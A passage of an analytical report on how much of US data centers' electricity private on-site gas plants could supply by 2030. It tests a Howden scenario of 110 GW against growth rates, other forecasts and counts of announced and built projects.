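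Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3 and take control in January 2027. TechRadar suggests they may obstruct efforts to loosen environmental rules. They can block new laws and hold hearings, but federal agencies can loosen many rules without a vote in Congress, and President Trump can veto bills that would stop them. The Delaware split also shows that not all Democrats oppose faster permits.

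Local opposition may be a more immediate obstacle. On the same day, voters sided against data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Arshad. Canary Media's *Voters gave a big middle finger to data centers* (2026) reports that Democrats who campaigned on reining in data centers also won congressional and governors' races. Allsup (2026) writes in *What the midterms mean for data center developers in PJM* that newly elected leaders in the region served by the grid operator PJM will help write the rules on when data centers must cut their power use.

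A question usually reaches the ballot where opposition is already strong, so the 41 measures are not a random sample of American towns. A summer survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, which is a better guide to national opinion, found that 61% of adults, and 70% of those under 30, opposed new data centers in their area.

Neither the votes nor the survey separates objections to data centers from objections to private power plants. Residents worried about bills might prefer a data center that generates its own electricity, while those who live next to the site might prefer that it use the grid. A developer that builds its own gas plant can avoid the utility's wait for a grid connection, but it still needs land and usually the approval of a local government whose voters may not want the plant or the data center.

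## How much of their own power data centers could have by 2030

Private plants will probably supply between 10% and 20% of US data center power in 2030, far below the 58% in Howden's scenario. Howden's 110 GW figure, which is not a forecast, is more useful as a warning about the size of the gap than as a guide to how much will be built. Small changes in the assumptions also change the figure a lot.

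### Where the 58% and the 110 GW come from

Howden's scenario holds data centers to a fixed share of the grid, so after n years private plants must supply this share of their power:

1 − ((1 + grid growth) ÷ (1 + data center growth))^n

With growth rates of 2% and 19%, the share is 54% after five years and 60% after six. Howden's "up to 58%" is between the two. The formula does not include data centers' 5% starting share of the grid, so the answer would be the same if they had started with 1% or 20%.

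The starting share does affect the number of gigawatts. The US has roughly 1,300 GW of power plants, and 5% of that is 65 GW:

| | After five years | After six years |
|---|---|---|
| Data center demand, growing 19% a year | 155 GW | 185 GW |
| 5% of the grid, growing 2% a year | 72 GW | 73 GW |
| Private supply needed | 83 GW | 111 GW |

The six-year column nearly matches Howden's 110 GW, and its 185 GW total is close to the 190 GW that Howden's figures imply. Howden may have counted six years, from the start of 2025 to the end of 2030, or assumed faster growth over five. The sixth year adds 28 GW, about as much on-site generation as S&P Global expects data centers to have in total by 2030.

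### Capacity or electricity used

Capacity is the most that power plants can produce at one moment, and the grid usually runs well below it. Arshad writes that data centers took 5% of grid capacity, but 5% would also be a fair estimate of their share of the electricity Americans use. *Powering Intelligence 2026*, a study by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), puts that share at 4% to 5% (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, 2026). The IET, a British engineering institution, reports another estimate of about 6%.

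The 110 GW figure makes sense only if Howden meant capacity rather than electricity use. Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026) puts US electricity use in 2025 at about 4,200 terawatt-hours (1 TWh is a million MWh). Five percent of that is 210 TWh, or an average of 24 GW. Holding that share until 2030 would take 31 to 41 GW of private power, about a third of Howden's figure. S&P Global counted 62.2 GW of US data center capacity in March 2026, which is 4.8% of the 1,300 GW of US generating capacity.

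The grid's 2% growth rate also fits capacity, since the US had roughly 800 GW of power plants in 2000. Electricity use grew more slowly. Decarbonisation Technology's *February 2026 Issue* (2026) charts federal data showing growth of 2.0% a year from 1990 to 2005, 0.1% from 2005 to 2020 and 1.7% since then, which works out to about 0.8% a year since 2000. One reason is that solar and wind farms run well below their maximum output most of the time, so a grid with more of them needs more capacity to produce the same electricity.

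### Twenty-five years at 19%

At 19% a year, data center power would have grown 77-fold between 2000 and 2025. The electricity data centers use cannot have grown that much.

Recent growth is roughly in line with this. Berkeley Lab estimates that data centers used 1.9% of U.S. electricity in 2018, or about 76 TWh. Mitsubishi Power's *U.S. Power Outlook and Long-Term Trends* (2025) cites an Energy Department figure of around 176 TWh for 2023, which implies growth of 18% a year.

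The 19% growth rate does not fit the earlier years. Extending it back from 2018 gives only about 3 TWh for the whole country in 2000, while Berkeley Lab's 2016 study of the sector implies about 29 TWh. The study found that data centers' electricity use nearly doubled from 2000 to 2005, rose 24% in the next five years, and grew only 4% from 2010 to 2014, when it reached about 70 TWh. From 2000 to 2023, use therefore grew about sixfold, or 8% a year.

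Both series could be right if Howden counted only large, dedicated data centers. In 2000 companies did much of their computing in their own server rooms, which commercial trackers mostly leave out. As that work moved to dedicated sites, their capacity could have grown much faster than the sector's total electricity use. This is a guess about Howden's method, but a 77-fold rise to 65 GW means capacity started at about 0.8 GW, which is plausible for the dedicated sites of 2000 and much too low for all computing.

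The tenfold gap in the headlines survives the change of measure, since 8% is ten times 0.8%. The need for private power does not survive it nearly as well:

| Growth rates used | Data centers | Grid | Private share after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US electricity use since 2000 | 8% | 0.8% | 29% |
| World data center electricity in 2025 | 17% | 2% | 50% |
| Howden's averages | 19% | 2% | 54% |
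| World data center electricity in 2026 | 26% | 2% | 65% |

The 17% comes from the International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, and the 26% is a forecast by the research firm Gartner (2026). S&P Global (2026) expects even faster growth in some US states, with demand rising 35.9% in Texas this year, to 13.5 GW, and more than 50% in Ohio and Iowa. So 19% is not an extreme assumption for the next year or two. Sustaining that rate through 2030 is harder, because each year's growth needs more chips, land and power than the last.

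### How 190 GW compares with other forecasts

Some forecasts give data centers' electricity use in terawatt-hours (TWh) per year, and others give their capacity in gigawatts (GW). Dividing TWh per year by 8.76 gives the average draw in GW, which is lower than capacity. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* forecasts that US data centers will use 728 TWh in 2030, an average of 83 GW. S&P Global forecasts 151.7 GW of capacity that year, so it appears to expect data centers to draw about 55% of their maximum on average.

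That ratio can also roughly convert EPRI's forecast, which is a share of US electricity, into gigawatts. Morgan Lewis' *2026 US Data Centers and Energy* (2026), a law firm's summary of S&P Global's research, says US generation could reach 5,200 TWh by 2030. The last column below assumes that data centers can take about 80 GW from the grid, which is Howden's 190 GW minus the 110 GW.

| Forecast for 2030 | As published | As capacity | Private supply needed to stay at 5% of the grid |
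|---|---|---|---|
| Howden's scenario | 110 GW, or 58% of the total | 190 GW | 110 GW |
| S&P Global | 151.7 GW | 152 GW | 72 GW |
| EPRI | 9% to 17% of US electricity | 97 to 184 GW | 17 to 104 GW |
| BloombergNEF, cited by Rabobank | 78 GW | 78 GW | None |

Howden's total is above every forecast in the table, though only slightly above the top of EPRI's range and S&P Global's separate forecast of 183.2 GW. Gartner expects data centers worldwide to need 290 GW by 2030, according to Free Press Journal. If US data centers needed 190 GW, they would account for about two-thirds of that, compared with roughly 60% today.

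BloombergNEF's number is harder to interpret because Marshall (2025), in *Data center boom may need 36% more power than previously thought*, also gives 78 GW as a BloombergNEF estimate, but for 2035. Marshall reports that the firm had since raised that estimate to 106 GW. Rabobank may have used a different BloombergNEF series or the wrong year. Even 106 GW is far below 190 GW.

Forecasters have mostly been raising their estimates. EPRI's new range for 2030 is 60% higher than its previous one, and Ben Levitt, an S&P Global analyst, said demand expectations had risen by about 30% a quarter since early 2024. These increases make it risky to rule out 190 GW.

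The 5% limit is a weaker assumption than the demand total. *Data centers' electricity use is soaring* (Aldern, 2026) reports that the largest data centers already account for 10% or more of the electricity sold in at least four states. Those states may have strained grids and angry voters, but their data centers still grew past 5%.

### What developers have announced and built

Several firms keep counts of private power projects. Their totals differ mainly because they include different things:

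| Who counted, in 2026 | What the total includes | Total | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanview, June | Behind-the-meter plants at US data centers | About 90 GW | 2 GW operating |
| Rabobank, May | All kinds of generation and storage planned alongside US data centers | Over 130 GW | Over 20 GW with equipment, fuel and permits |
| S&P Global, June | Projects planning to share a site with a data center, at maximum capacity | 180 GW | About 50 GW expected within five years |
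| Global Energy Monitor, mid-year | US gas plants meant to power data centers directly | 189 GW | Includes plants under construction |
| BloombergNEF, November | Gas plants announced alongside US data centers | 165 GW | Not a construction forecast |

The total from Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks energy projects, nearly doubled from 97 GW at the end of 2025, according to Down To Earth (2026). The BloombergNEF figures, reported in EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026), include another 16 GW outside the US.

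Very little of this capacity was running in the first half of 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports that in March, BloombergNEF found 2 GW of on-site gas power operating at data centers worldwide and about 7.5 GW under construction, out of 114 GW planned.

Thomas (2026), in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, reports that operating capacity nearly doubled between Cleanview's June report and October, and capacity under construction roughly quadrupled. If Cleanview counted the same way both times, almost 4 GW was running by October, more than the 3 GW it had expected by the end of the year. Thomas also reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, went from an insignificant buyer of on-site gas power to one of the largest.

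Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Data Centers Turning to Off-Grid Gas Plants* (2026) puts total announced capacity at over 115 GW as of October, with only a small fraction operating or under construction. An earlier Cleanview count of 97 GW included plants with start dates as late as the early 2030s, according to Gulf News' *AI data centers drive off-grid gas boom, rivaling Mexico’s power capacity*.

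Fermi America's Project Matador shows how misleading an announcement can be. The company's website described the project as under construction, but Cleanview's satellite images showed no noticeable activity for months. Fermi had no tenant, and without one it could not raise the money to build. By contrast, a gas-engine plant at Novva's data center in West Jordan, Utah, recently became one of the largest in operation with almost no press coverage.

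Outsiders struggle to tell the two kinds of project apart. Jenny Martos, who wrote Global Energy Monitor's report, called it "nearly impossible" in Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* (2026). Global Energy Monitor (2026) found that more than three-quarters of the gas capacity planned worldwide for all customers was at an early stage. In the first half of the year, developers delayed the start of about 45 GW.

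About 30% of proposed US gas plants have eventually operated, according to a Thomas estimate that HumanProgress quotes. Applying that rate to BloombergNEF's 165 GW gives roughly 50 GW, though not necessarily by 2030. Data center projects could do better than the average because their customers are rich and in a hurry, or worse because announcing a project costs little.

### How much could be running by 2030

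According to Rabobank, S&P Global allowed for these problems by checking permits, equipment orders, fuel contracts and construction schedules, and expected 22 to 32 GW of on-site generation by 2030. S&P Global describes this as about a quarter of new data center demand. Its capacity forecasts imply 89.5 GW of new demand between March 2026 and 2030, and a quarter of that is about 22 GW, the bottom of the range.

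A quarter of new demand is a smaller share of total demand. The 22 to 32 GW would be 15% to 21% of the 152 GW total. The plants will deliver less than that if the range includes spare machines. Rabobank assumes that an on-site plant needs 40% to 65% more capacity than its data center uses, which would reduce the deliverable power to 13 to 23 GW, or 9% to 15% of the total.

The same allowance makes 110 GW look even harder to reach. Delivering that much would take 154 to 182 GW of machines, so by 2030 developers would need to finish building roughly everything BloombergNEF has counted in the US.

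Data centers would also have to add capacity much faster. Cleanview expects 5 to 13 GW of behind-the-meter capacity by the end of 2027, depending on delays. Reaching S&P Global's range by the end of 2030 would then require adding 3 to 9 GW a year, while reaching 110 GW would require at least 32 GW a year, even without spares. GE Vernova currently ships about 20 GW of gas equipment a year to all its customers. SMRs will add little, since Rabobank expects less than 2 GW of them in the US before 2033.

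If S&P Global is right about both demand and private supply, the grid would have to serve the other 120 to 130 GW. Data centers would then take 8% to 9% of grid capacity in 2030 instead of 5%. Levitt said utilities had planned for 700 TWh of new data center demand over the next five years, nearly twice the increase S&P Global forecasts between 2025 and 2030.

Plans do not guarantee power. PJM's auction for the year starting in mid-2027 fell 6.6 GW short of its capacity target, even though prices hit the legal maximum. POWER Magazine's *AI's Obstacle* (2026), an industry-contributed article about generators and batteries, warns that data center demand could exceed grid supply by more than 50 GW in 2030. That is about half of Howden's 110 GW and well above what S&P Global expects private plants to provide. If the shortage is that large, many data centers will probably open late.

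### Bridge power or permanent plants

S&P Global says most analysts expect on-site plants to supply data centers only until the grid can meet demand. Instrumental's *Turbine Manufacturing is a Limiting Factor in the AI Datacenter Build Out* reports that Siemens Energy, which sells turbines, also says most data centers plan to connect to the grid eventually, though some developers intend to stay behind the meter indefinitely.

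*AI meets the grid* (2026), a survey by the consulting firm Capgemini's research institute, seems to point the other way. It reports that 29% of data center executives worldwide already generate power on site and another 39% plan to within two years, and concludes that on-site generation is changing from a stopgap into a long-term strategy. But the survey counts solar panels and fuel cells as well as gas turbines, and executives who plan to install a generator may still plan to switch to the grid later.

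Contracts and purchases are better evidence because they commit money. Besides its ten-year deal with Williams in Ohio, Meta has a 15-year contract with the utility Entergy for 2.5 GW of gas plants in Louisiana, which Rabobank counts as behind-the-meter. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid $4.75 billion for Intersect Power, a developer that builds power plants alongside data centers. Neither company appears to be planning to leave the power business once the grid can supply its data centers.

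Equipment costs also make on-site power expensive if a data center uses it for only a few years before connecting to the grid. Rabobank puts gas engines at $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt. At $1,850, with 50% spare capacity and a data center that draws 85% of its maximum on average, the engines cost about $37 per MWh over ten years or about $124 over three, before interest, fuel or any resale value. Rabobank estimates the total cost of grid power at $90 to $95 per MWh. The high cost of short-term use supports BloombergNEF's warning that temporary plants may stay.

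Many plants could end up as backup. Rabobank notes that once a data center is connected to the grid, its gas engines can replace the diesel generators it would otherwise need. The engines would stay permanently, but the site would no longer run on them every day, so installed gigawatts would overstate how much electricity data centers generate for themselves.

The dispute may matter less for 2030 than it seems, because many data centers will still be using temporary power sources while they wait for the grid. According to Rabobank, Ohio Power told PJM in late 2025 that it could not reliably serve any of the 13 GW of new data center demand in its territory until the last quarter of 2031.
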